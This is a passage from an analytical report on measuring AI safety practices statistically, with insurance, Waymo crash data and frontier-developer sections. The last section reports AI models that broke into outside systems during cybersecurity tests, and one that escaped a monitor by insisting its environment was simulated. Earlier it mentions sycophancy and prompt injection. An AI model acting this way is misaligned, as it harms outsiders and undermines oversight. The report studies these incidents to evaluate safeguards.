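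Here p₁ is the yearly frequency without the practice and p₂ is the frequency with it. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so a practice with no effect would still produce a "significant" difference in one study out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of the assumed size, at 80 percent.

To detect a fall from 2 to 1.5 percent, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.000025, or about 10,800 deployments in each group. Other assumptions give very different numbers:

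| Outcome | Without the practice | With it | Deployments per group | Expected events in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents, cut by a quarter | 2% | 1.5% | 10,800 | 380 |
| Incidents, cut by half | 2% | 1% | 2,300 | 70 |
| Near misses, cut by a quarter | 20% | 15% | 900 | 320 |
| Rare incidents, cut by a quarter | 0.2% | 0.15% | 110,000 | 380 |

In the three rows with a one-quarter reduction, the number of deployments ranges from 900 to 110,000, but the number of events hardly changes. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) reports the same pattern in simulations. When the researchers added records but kept the number of events fixed, the power of a standard test stayed between 50 and 60 percent. When they raised the number of events to 500, every test they tried detected the effect every time. An insurer with 40 incidents therefore gains little by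 adding thousands of incident-free customers to its data.

A study that counts near misses can be much smaller, but only some kinds of near miss are suitable. Wrong payments that staff stop can't be used, because they occur only where staff check payments. Wrong payments that suppliers send back would be better, since a firm can count them the same way with or without an approval step. Even then, the result applies to real losses only if approval is equally good at catching wrong payments that would be returned and those that would be lost.

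The formula assumes two groups of equal size. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives a version for unequal groups. If 96 percent of deployments have the practice, as 96 percent of Marsh McLennan's firms had hardening, the number of deployments needed to detect a fall from 2 to 1.5 percent rises from about 21,600 to about 133,000. Only about 5,300 of those would lack the practice, and the precision of the comparison depends mostly on that smaller group.

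A study that is too small can also overstate a practice's benefit. If the true frequencies are 3 and 2 percent and the insurer studies 1,000 firms of each kind, it has only about a 30 percent chance of finding a significant difference. The observed gap would have to be roughly 1.4 percentage points to be significant, but the true gap is one point, so any significant result would overstate the benefit by more than a third. With about 3,800 firms in each group, the insurer would have an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference, which is the usual target.

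A larger sample does not remove confounding. If firms with the practice also run systems that are safer for other reasons, more data makes the estimate of the practice's effect more precise but no less biased.

### When nothing has gone wrong

Some deployers will have no incidents at all. If the true yearly frequency is p, the chance that n deployment-years pass without an incident is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest frequency that still leaves a 5 percent chance of a clean record is approximately:

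upper limit = 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if no incidents occur in n trials, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on their frequency is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications. With no incidents in 300 deployment-years, the true frequency could still be about 1 percent per deployment-year. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would take 3,000 deployment-years without an incident.

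The rule holds only if someone would have noticed any incident that occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. If a deployer detects only half of its incidents, the limit doubles, from 1 to 2 percent in this example.

How much a clean record shows about a practice depends on how many incidents there would have been without it, as with At-Bay's monitoring customers. If the incident rate without the practice is 2 percent a year, 300 deployment-years would normally bring six incidents, and the chance of none is about 0.2 percent. If the rate is 0.5 percent, the chance of none is 22 percent.

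*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using the rule of three to compare treatments, because people may compare an upper limit for one with an observed frequency for the other. Suppose one practice has no incidents in 300 deployment-years and another has two. The first has an upper limit of 1 percent and the second an observed frequency of 0.67 percent, so a careless reader might prefer the second. The second practice's upper limit, calculated on the same basis, is about 2.1 percent.

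### How much weight a small record deserves

When a group has few claims, insurers price its coverage by blending its own record, weighted by its credibility, with a broader average. *Credibility Methods Applied to Life, Health, and Pensions* (Atkinson, 2019) gives the usual threshold for full weight as 1,082 claims. With that many, the observed claim frequency will fall within 5 percent of the true one nine times in ten.

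The derivation is short. If claims occur independently, a group that should have N claims will have somewhat more or fewer by chance, with a standard deviation of √N. Nine results in ten fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the expected number, so the standard requires:

1.645 × √N = 0.05 × N, which gives N = (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² = 1,082

The 5 percent margin and the 90 percent probability are conventions. At 90 percent probability, a 10 percent margin would require 271 claims, while a 1 percent margin at 98 percent probability would require about 54,000.

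For a group with fewer claims, the weight is:

credibility = √(claims ÷ 1,082)

With 43 claims, the credibility is about 20 percent. If those claims came from 2,150 deployment-years, the group's own claim frequency is 2 percent. If the insurer's broader average is 3 percent, its estimate for the group is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 3, or 2.8 percent. The formula uses a square root because this limits the random swings in the blended estimate to what they would be with a full 1,082 claims, as the textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* shows.

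Some insurers and regulators would ignore a record this small. American tax rules for pension plans use the same threshold, applied to deaths instead of claims, but give no weight to the record of a plan with fewer than 100 deaths.

Credibility is a sensible way to set a price, but it works poorly for judging whether a practice reduces harm. The 2.8 percent figure makes the practice look barely effective, even though most of that figure comes from customers outside the group. A researcher should report the group's own frequency with its margin of error. Atkinson warns that the broader average can also mislead if it comes from insurers with different kinds of customers.

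### A few very large losses

The threshold of 1,082 assumes that every claim costs the same. If a group has 99 claims of $10,000 and one of $5 million, its average claim is $59,900, but it would be $10,000 without the largest.

When sizes vary, the textbook's standard for total losses is:

claims needed = 1,082 × [1 + (standard deviation of claim size ÷ average claim size)²]

For the mix above, that comes to about 75,000 claims. Even this may be too few, because one more large loss could change the estimated standard deviation.

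Actuaries often describe large losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss falls steadily as the amount doubles. How quickly it falls makes an enormous difference:

| When the amount doubles, the chance of a loss at least that large falls to | Claims needed for full credibility |
|---|---|
| One-eighth | 4,300 |
| About 18% | 6,500 |
| About 23% | 23,800 |
| One-quarter or more | No number is enough |

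In the last row the standard deviation is infinite. The tail of the distribution is so heavy that the next loss can always outweigh much of what came before, and the average never stabilizes in the way the formula requires.

Trout and colleagues see signs that AI losses are moving in this direction. They contrast a refund that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 with a 2025 lawsuit in which Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, blamed Google's AI search feature for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. They also expect some recent wrongful-death suits to settle for millions. The trend is plausible because firms now trust AI with more important work, but these cases are weak evidence for it. The largest loss tends to rise as incidents accumulate, even if the typical incident stays the same, and AI use grew 19-fold between 2023 and 2025 by the group's own index.

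An analyst can limit the problem by capping each loss at, say, $100,000 when comparing averages, and describing losses above the cap individually. In the example, the cap brings the average down to $10,900. But capping hides the benefit of any practice that mainly prevents huge losses, such as a spending limit. To judge such practices, an analyst could count how often losses exceed a fixed amount, but that also requires many incidents.

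### Borrowing a starting estimate

Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers new to AI agents draw on decades of claims for similar failures by people and products, such as professional negligence and copyright infringement. Bayesian credibility combines that older experience with the new. The insurer chooses a starting estimate from the related line of insurance and decides how much AI experience should carry the same weight. As AI claims accumulate, they gradually outweigh the starting estimate.

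Suppose the insurer uses claims against human bookkeepers to estimate a claim frequency of 1 percent for bookkeeping agents, and gives that estimate the same weight as 200 deployment-years with two claims. It then observes 300 deployment-years with no claims. The combined total is two claims in 500 deployment-years, or 0.4 percent. This estimate is more realistic than zero and less pessimistic than the 1 percent upper limit from the rule of three.

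The choice of weight is a judgement that affects the estimate. If the insurer had treated the bookkeepers' record as worth 2,000 years, the estimate would have fallen only to 0.87 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* defends such judgements, arguing that "it is better to be candid than conservative" because a deliberately pessimistic figure can distort later calculations. This seems right for pricing. To test a claim that a practice works, the analyst should repeat the calculation with several starting estimates and check whether the conclusion holds. Agents may also fail in ways that bookkeepers don't, such as repeating one error across every client's accounts in a single night.

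### When deployments share a model

All these formulas assume that deployments fail independently. However, according to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80 percent of the market for business access to models, so a fault at one of these companies can affect thousands of firms at the same time.

Statisticians deal with similar groups in medical trials, where patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other. Rutterford and colleagues describe the usual correction, called the design effect. Dividing the sample by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent deployments that would carry the same information:

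effective sample = deployments ÷ [1 + (deployments per provider − 1) × correlation]

The correlation is the share of all variation in outcomes that comes from differences between providers. With 10,000 deployments spread evenly over three providers and a correlation of 0.01, the effective sample is 10,000 ÷ (1 + 3,332 × 0.01), or about 290. A million deployments would raise it only to just under 300, because it cannot exceed the number of providers divided by the correlation.

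Even a correlation of 0.01 matters when incidents are rare. At an average frequency of 2 percent, it means the providers' own frequencies have a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. If the correlation were 0.001, the effective sample would be about 2,300 instead of 290. Nobody can estimate the correlation well from three providers, and Rutterford and colleagues recommend a different measure when the outcome is very rare, so the 290 is an illustration of the danger rather than a measurement.

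The figure matters most for estimating the overall frequency of incidents, or for judging something that a provider does for all its customers, such as filtering outputs. For a practice of that kind, there are effectively only three cases to compare. For a practice that deployers choose themselves, such as human approval, an analyst can compare customers of the same provider with and without it. A fault in the model affects both groups, so this comparison recovers much of the lost information.

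An analysis that ignores which provider each deployment uses can mistake one provider's failure for the effect of a safety practice. Suppose 1,000 deployments have human approval and 1,000 don't, approval has no effect, and each group would normally have 20 incidents. One provider then releases a faulty update that causes an incident at 10 percent of its customers. If it supplies 800 of the first group and 200 of the second, the totals become 100 and 40. Approval now has a relative risk of 2.5, and the result looks statistically secure because there are so many incidents, even though the extra 100 all came from a single event.

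Something like this happened on a small scale in 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable and withdrew the change about a week later, after users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. Trout and colleagues point out two protections against shared failures. Providers maintain several kinds of model that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup works well in an outage, which everyone notices, but it helps less when a model keeps running and gives subtly worse answers.

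Insurers can't remove this risk by covering more customers. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* gives a formula for what remains after an insurer has pooled an unlimited number of them:

remaining standard deviation = √[q × (1 − q)] × extra average loss in a bad year

Suppose the yearly chance of a shared failure, q, is 5 percent, and a shared failure raises the average loss per customer from $1,000 to $21,000. The long-run average is then $2,000, with a standard deviation of about $4,400 from year to year. An insurer could learn this only from more years of data. A ten-year record would have a 60 percent chance of containing no shared failure, and an insurer that relied on such a record would charge half of what it needed.

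### How quickly the data age

Waiting ten years also creates a problem, because a claim about an old model may not describe a new one. The new model may have stopped inventing refund policies, and its owner may have given it access to the payment system. Failures would then differ in both frequency and severity. The textbook formulas for blending old and new experience assume that a customer's risk stays the same over time.

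Trout and colleagues argue that actuarial models of AI will always lag behind reality. They report that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, and that new uses and weaknesses appear at a similar pace. A customer's risk can change considerably before they renew their policy. They estimate that developing an AI agent, deploying it and learning from the results takes about eight months, compared with ten years for cars.

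On that schedule, each deployment would supply only eight months of experience before the model changed, so the comparison that needed 10,800 deployments per group for a year would need 16,200 per group. Claims that take two years to settle would concern a model three generations old.

The argument is strong for prices, which depend on the actual frequency and size of losses, but weaker for the relative risk of a practice. In Srivastava and Sah's formula, some practices affect only the chance that a failure causes harm. An agent without permission to delete files can't delete them by mistake, however often the underlying model errs. If a new model makes half as many errors as the old one, incidents should fall by half both with and without the permission limit, leaving the relative risk unchanged.

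This holds only if the limit doesn't change how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah note that the degree of automation may affect failures, for example if firms test their most automated systems more thoroughly. A firm that trusts its limits may also give the agent harder work.

More capable models can weaken the permission limits placed on them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Permission limits depend on the software that enforces them, so evidence from agents that could not break that software may not apply to agents that can.

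Some safety practices probably stay effective longer than others. Trout and colleagues contrast filters that try to recognise malicious instructions, which an inventive attacker can get past, with CaMeL, a defence that keeps an agent's instructions separate from the data it reads. Defences like CaMeL should stay effective longer because they don't rely on recognising each new attack. Human approval may last longer than filters but not as long as CaMeL, because as errors become rarer and harder to spot, staff may check less carefully and miss a larger share of those that remain.

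Analysts can test whether a practice's effect holds across models by calculating the relative risk separately for each model version. If a spending limit halves large losses under three successive models, even though the underlying frequency of those losses differs between models, an insurer has good reason to expect a similar reduction under the fourth, but it would still need new data to set the price.

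## Driverless cars: a case with claims and mileage data

Driverless cars have better loss data than any other use of AI. Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes the miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. If one of them damages another car, that car's owner can claim against Waymo's liability insurance. Since 2021 a federal order has also required companies to report crashes involving driverless cars. Police and insurers have decades of records on human drivers in the same cities, so analysts can compare crashes and claims per mile for driverless cars and human drivers.

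### Liability claims

Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, made the first comparison based on claims. Waymo (2023) announced the results, which covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo supplied its own claims and mileage, and its staff were among the researchers, so the study was not independent.

For the human benchmark, Swiss Re took liability claims against private cars in the postcodes where Waymo operated and divided them by the estimated miles those cars had driven. A liability claim arises only when somebody holds the driver responsible, so a crash in which another driver hits a Waymo car from behind would not normally count against Waymo.

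Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had three property-damage claims, or 0.78 per million miles, which is 76 percent below the human drivers' rate of 3.26. It had no injury claims. At the human rate of 1.11 injury claims per million miles, it would have had about four, and the chance of having none would have been about 1.5 percent.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) objected that the estimated human mileage might be wrong. If people had driven twice as far as Swiss Re assumed, their claim rate would halve and Waymo's advantage in property damage would fall from 76 to 52 percent.

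A second study made this objection much less important. Over 25.3 million miles in four cities, Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, where human drivers would have had about 78 and 26. Swiss Re would have had to underestimate human mileage almost ninefold to produce the property-damage gap by mistake. Compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety features, Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims (Waymo, 2024). Some claims from the last months of driving may have arrived after the study ended, but there would have to be very many of them to close a gap of that size.

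### Crash records

Waymo has since driven more than ten times as far. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported the company's latest analysis in November. The analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury over those miles than human drivers would have had.

The figures for human drivers come from police records. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that, by federal researchers' estimate, are never reported to police. Without this correction, the reduction would be 74 percent. Crashes in which an airbag deployed are a useful check because Waymo doesn't correct them for underreporting. They were also 82 percent less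 frequent.

The main independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. It covers 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even very minor crashes during those years, while human drivers report far fewer, so the researchers read the companies' descriptions of 977 crashes. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. Two of the three researchers had to agree; otherwise all three discussed the case. After exclusions, 736 crashes remained. The researchers judged 22 percent of these reportable or possibly reportable, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars.

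| Study | Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re, 3.8 million miles | Property-damage claims | 3 | 12 | 76% (29–95) |
| Swiss Re, 25.3 million miles | Property-damage claims | 9 | 78 | 88% (78–95) |
| Swiss Re, 25.3 million miles | Injury claims | 2 | 26 | 92% (72–99) |
| IIHS, 50 million miles | Crashes people would report | 64 | 203 | 68% (60–75) |
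| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Crashes with any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85) |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Crashes with serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99) |

The intervals allow for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark, which are the greater danger in the larger studies.

The IIHS figure also depends on which crashes the researchers judged reportable. They considered their method cautious because police were involved in only 68 percent of the crashes they judged clearly reportable. But police were also involved in 16 percent of the much larger group they judged not reportable. By these percentages, police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, slightly more than the 159 the researchers counted. Raising Waymo's total in proportion would lower the reduction from 68 to 64 percent.

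### Which human drivers to compare with

The two analyses of crash records differ on where Waymo does best. Waymo calculated that its cars had 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 71 percent fewer in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues found 35 percent fewer reportable crashes in San Francisco and 76 percent fewer in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that their smaller San Francisco reduction may come from inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

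The choice of area probably matters more. Waymo's own injury rates in the two cities are similar, but its human benchmarks are far apart:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Phoenix | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's cars | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Waymo's human benchmark | 1.95 | 6.71 |
| The same benchmark without the correction for unreported crashes | 1.33 | 4.56 |
| IIHS's human benchmark | 1.33 | 1.27 |

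Without the correction, the two human benchmarks match in Phoenix, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high as the IIHS one. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets its cars use most. Waymo's approach compares more similar driving conditions, but the size of the reduction then depends heavily on a statistical adjustment. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco would still be 47 percent below the IIHS benchmark.

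Another objection is that many of Waymo's cars are empty, so there is nobody inside to hurt. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of the 64 crashes. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, an independent paper on several companies' driverless cars, Jang (2026) compared the share of fairly serious crashes that injured somebody. The share was 66 percent for human drivers, 28 percent for all driverless cars, and 44 percent for driverless cars with people inside. Empty cars therefore explained about 42 percent of the gap between human drivers and driverless cars.

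Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not its cars are occupied. The airbag result is a strong reply, and a rough calculation also supports Waymo. If its cars were empty for half their miles and every injury crash had happened on the other half, the rate on occupied miles would be about 1.35 injury crashes per million, still 64 percent below the human benchmark.

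Driverless cars might also cause crashes by braking abruptly, so that other drivers run into them. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often per mile than they rear-ended each other. That estimate comes from only 13 crashes and is just consistent with no difference, but it doesn't suggest that abrupt braking is a problem. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 percent less often than human drivers did, based on two crashes.

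Some critics think the average human driver is too low a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car "safe", and Waymo says it aims to measure the effect on roads as they are now. Both are right, but a city deciding whether to replace taxis with driverless cars needs to know how taxi drivers compare. A report by Impact NYC claimed that Waymo had a much higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than New York's for-hire cars. Andrew Miller, who writes a transport newsletter, calls the claim wrong, and it does look unlikely. Waymo had three serious crashes, or one every 90 million miles. For the claim to be true, the New York drivers would have to go even further between serious crashes, but human drivers in Waymo's benchmark go about 5 million miles.

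Deaths are too rare to compare Waymo's record with that of human drivers yet. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New Republic (*Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*) that Waymo would need to drive a billion miles first. At the rate IIHS found, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles and 22 in a billion. With 22 expected, a study would have a fair chance of detecting a reduction by half.

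For years, nearly all of this research came from Waymo or its partners. In The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, the journalist Timothy Lee acknowledged this problem but pointed out that outsiders could use the same public data and none had. IIHS has since done its own study, which relied on Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions but used a benchmark IIHS chose, and found a large reduction.

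### What companies must report

Those descriptions come from crash reports that NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, has collected since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order covers cars that drive themselves and cars that steer and brake under a driver's supervision. For driverless cars, a company must report a qualifying crash if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

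At first the order covered any physical contact. Since 16 June 2025 it has set minimum levels of property damage close to the thresholds for police reports, typically $1,000. This makes comparisons with human drivers easier, but a fall in the total after that date may reflect only the new threshold. According to Waymo, the reporting form also lost its postcode field in June 2025 and regained it that September.

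The order's biggest gap is that it doesn't require companies to report their mileage. IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. If a company keeps its mileage private, nobody outside the company can calculate its crash rate, even if it reports every crash.

The records also need a lot of cleaning. The 1,692 records IIHS started with described only 977 separate crashes, because companies file updates and two companies may report the same event. Some descriptions are partly or wholly blacked out. Jang found that the written description didn't mention the police in at least 237 of the 512 crashes where another field named a police agency.

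Even simple fields in the crash data can mislead. Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in 2023, entered a remote operator. Jang shows that a search for "none" from 2021 to 2024 returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Towing is also a poor measure of severity, because companies collect any car that can't resume driving itself, even after a light bump. So only the driverless car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was.

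The companies also write the crash reports. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and NHTSA later took action against Cruise for failing to report the crash fully. A legal duty to report makes such omissions riskier for the company, but the regulator still has to discover them.

In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said Waymo's cars were safer "on a limited scale" but also called for better federal data. The institute wants that data to include monthly mileage by location, one main record per crash and standard codes for damage and injuries. These changes would add little burden for companies, since they already have the information.

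### What an average crash rate can miss

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Fortune, several of the cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. The company says nobody was hurt and no cars collided.

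These near misses could not have changed the 82 percent figure, which covers only ordinary streets. If Waymo had included freeways, they would have added miles but no crashes, making its record look slightly better even though they revealed a weakness that could kill a road worker.

An average can also hide a brief but serious fault. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total as 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, which means the company drove roughly 4 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. At Waymo's usual crash rate, that mileage produces two or three injury crashes a week. If a faulty update made such crashes ten times as frequent for one week, there would be about 24 more of them, but the overall reduction would fall only from 82 to 80 percent.

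Recalls address faults of this kind, because many cars share the same software or parts. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reported in November that one of the two recalls had no fix yet. Driverless cars can crash less often than human drivers and still need a recall. A regulator needs the crash rate to judge whether driverless cars reduce harm overall, and reports of individual failures to decide where and when the cars should run.

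### Testing one safety feature at a time

Waymo's record covers a whole system, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from the sensors, the software, the cautious speeds or the staff who advise the cars remotely. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS that insurers also fund, comes much closer to testing a single safety practice. It compares insurance claims for cars with and without a particular feature, such as automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent.

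Insurers send HLDI the identification number of each car they cover, the dates of cover and any claims. The number gives the make, model and year, and carmakers can list the individual cars that have an optional feature. HLDI then calculates claims per year of cover separately for damage to the insured car, damage to other people's property and injuries. It uses regression to adjust for differences such as the driver's age and where the owner keeps the car. HLDI doesn't rely on owners to report whether their cars have the feature, so it avoids the unreliable answers that affect studies of cyber insurance.

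A 2023 joint summary by IIHS and HLDI reports that cars with automatic braking had 50 percent fewer crashes into the vehicle in front. Claims for damage to other vehicles fell by 14 percent, and claims for injuries to people in those vehicles fell by 24 percent. The 50 and 14 percent figures are consistent, because crashes into the vehicle in front are about a quarter of all crashes, according to Waymo's website, and halving them would cut the total by around 12 percent. Multi-factor authentication showed a similar gap between its effect on the attacks it stops and its effect on a firm's total claims.

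The benefit has also lasted as the technology changed. PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the American government, reported in 2025 that automatic braking prevented 46 percent of such crashes in cars from the 2015 to 2017 model years and 52 percent in cars from the 2021 to 2023 model years.

Confounding remains possible, because people who pay extra for a safety feature may drive more carefully. An analyst could check whether their cars also have fewer theft claims, which braking should not affect. The problem is smaller when a carmaker fits the feature to every car of a model, since buyers can't choose whether to have it. The newer cars may still differ from older ones in other ways.

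An AI version of HLDI would need an identifier for each deployment, like a car's identification number, linked to the deployment's model version and safeguards. Trout and colleagues want insurers to support a research body for AI agents, partly modelled on IIHS.

### Cars, chatbots and software agents

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, use driverless cars to warn against treating incident reports as a ready-made comparison of AI systems. Even for cars, a fair comparison required IIHS to read hundreds of crash descriptions and depended on one company's voluntary mileage figures. Chatbots and software agents present more difficulties:

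| | Driverless cars | Chatbots | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Miles, which Waymo publishes by city | Conversations, which developers count but seldom publish in detail | Actions or requests, mostly in private company logs |
| Baseline | Human drivers in the same area | Often unclear: an older model, a human adviser or no advice at all | Staff doing the same task, if the firm has recorded their errors |
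| Reporting | A federal duty that includes many crashes without injuries | Duties limited mainly to severe incidents at large developers | Few duties for ordinary business losses |
| Attribution | A collision has a time, a place and sensor records, though fault may be in dispute | Harm may build up over months and have several causes | Logs can trace an action, but a wrong result may look normal for months |
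| Speed of change | Frequent software updates, but the same basic task | New models that can change behaviour across all conversations | Changes in models, tools, permissions and the tasks themselves |

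## Judging the practices of frontier AI developers

Comparing firms with and without a safeguard requires many firms, but only about half a dozen companies build the most capable AI models. They tend to adopt similar safety practices at about the same time, and when one of their models contributes to harm, the loss usually falls on a customer or a stranger. The disasters people fear most, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, have not happened, so there are no claims to study. Anyone judging which of these companies' practices work has to rely mostly on near misses, tests and expert judgement.

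### Why six developers are too few

Suppose six developers had equal amounts of use over a year, with these practices and serious incidents:

| Developer | Outside testing before release | Live monitoring | Staged release | Serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| D | No | No | Yes | 4 |
| E | No | No | No | 3 |
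| F | No | No | No | 5 |

The three developers with outside testing had two incidents in total, and the other three had 12. The developers with outside testing were also the ones with live monitoring, so the table can't show whether testing, monitoring or both explain the difference. The three developers that used staged release, offering a model to a few customers first, had five incidents, and the other three had nine. Most of that gap arises because two of the three developers using staged release also had outside testing and live monitoring.

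Even when developers differ in only one practice, chance can make that practice look effective. There are 20 ways to pick three developers out of six, so if a practice had no effect, the three that happened to adopt it would still be the three with the fewest incidents one time in 20. No result from six developers split evenly can be stronger evidence than that. If an analyst checked 20 useless practices, each adopted by three developers at random, there would be a 64 percent chance that, for at least one practice, the three adopters had the fewest incidents.

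Following one developer over time doesn't solve the problem, because developers change several practices at once. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published the following month, describes automated searches of past tests and a new classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. The company also improved the security of its test environments, set conditions for outside partners, and released new models in the same period. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were taking steps such as offering models to selected partners first, slowing some releases and pausing some training. If incidents now fall at both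 companies, the totals won't show which change was responsible.

Insurance claims would be little help in judging developers' safety practices even if there were more developers to compare. Suppose an update makes a model more likely to obey instructions hidden in an email, and a law firm's agent running on that model sends client files to a stranger. The firm claims on its own cyber policy. Its insurer may ask about the firm's safeguards but has little reason to ask how the developer tested the update. If a criminal uses the model to write malware, the victim may never learn that a model was involved. The new reporting laws in California and New York should bring some severe incidents to officials' attention, but severe incidents will also be the rarest.

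There have been no catastrophes, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low. By the rule of three, five years without a catastrophe at each of six developers would rule out only a yearly chance above about 10 percent per developer. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would take 500 years without a catastrophe at all six, and their models would have to stay equally dangerous throughout.

### What developers can count

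Developers know about many more failures than insurers do. They close accounts for misuse, monitor their own staff's use of the models and keep transcripts of tests. Counts of closed accounts depend too much on how well a developer detects abuse. Transcripts are more promising because they also include the runs in which nothing went wrong.

The rate still depends heavily on which runs the developer includes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked a model called Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

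The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July had a different cause. According to the company's September assessment, models in an outside partner's tests were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents across six runs. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious, apart from a fourth incident it had already identified.

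| Search | Runs with unauthorised actions | Runs or transcripts searched | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first scan | 6 | About 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider scan | 7 | About 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

AISI's rate is about 14 million times Anthropic's. Part of the gap comes from different definitions, since AISI's nine runs include any unsanctioned action that affected outsiders, while Anthropic counted break-ins. Most of it arises because every AISI run gave a model a hacking task and a live connection, whereas most of the 481 million transcripts probably involved neither. AISI's rate better indicates what this model does when it has the opportunity, but it comes from only 43 runs of one exercise, so the true rate could be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent. An analyst judging a rule that keeps test environments offline would need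 the count across all the transcripts, because the rule works by removing the opportunity.

Even a search of this size can miss incidents if the searchers don't know where to look. Anthropic's first scan missed the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026. The company found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for an upcoming investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Until then, the incident count for January would have been zero.

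Transcripts also let a developer replay a past failure to see whether a new safeguard would have stopped it. Anthropic reports that the cybersecurity filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three of the main incidents, and that a filter for autonomous coding would have blocked two. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident. The model in that incident kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no one was being harmed.

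Replays come closer to testing a single practice than anything in the six-developer table, because only the safeguard changes. But with just three incidents, a filter that catches only 37 percent of such attacks would still catch all three about one time in 20. A developer can also tune a new monitor to failures the developer already knows about, so a fairer test would use incidents that were discovered after the monitor was finished.

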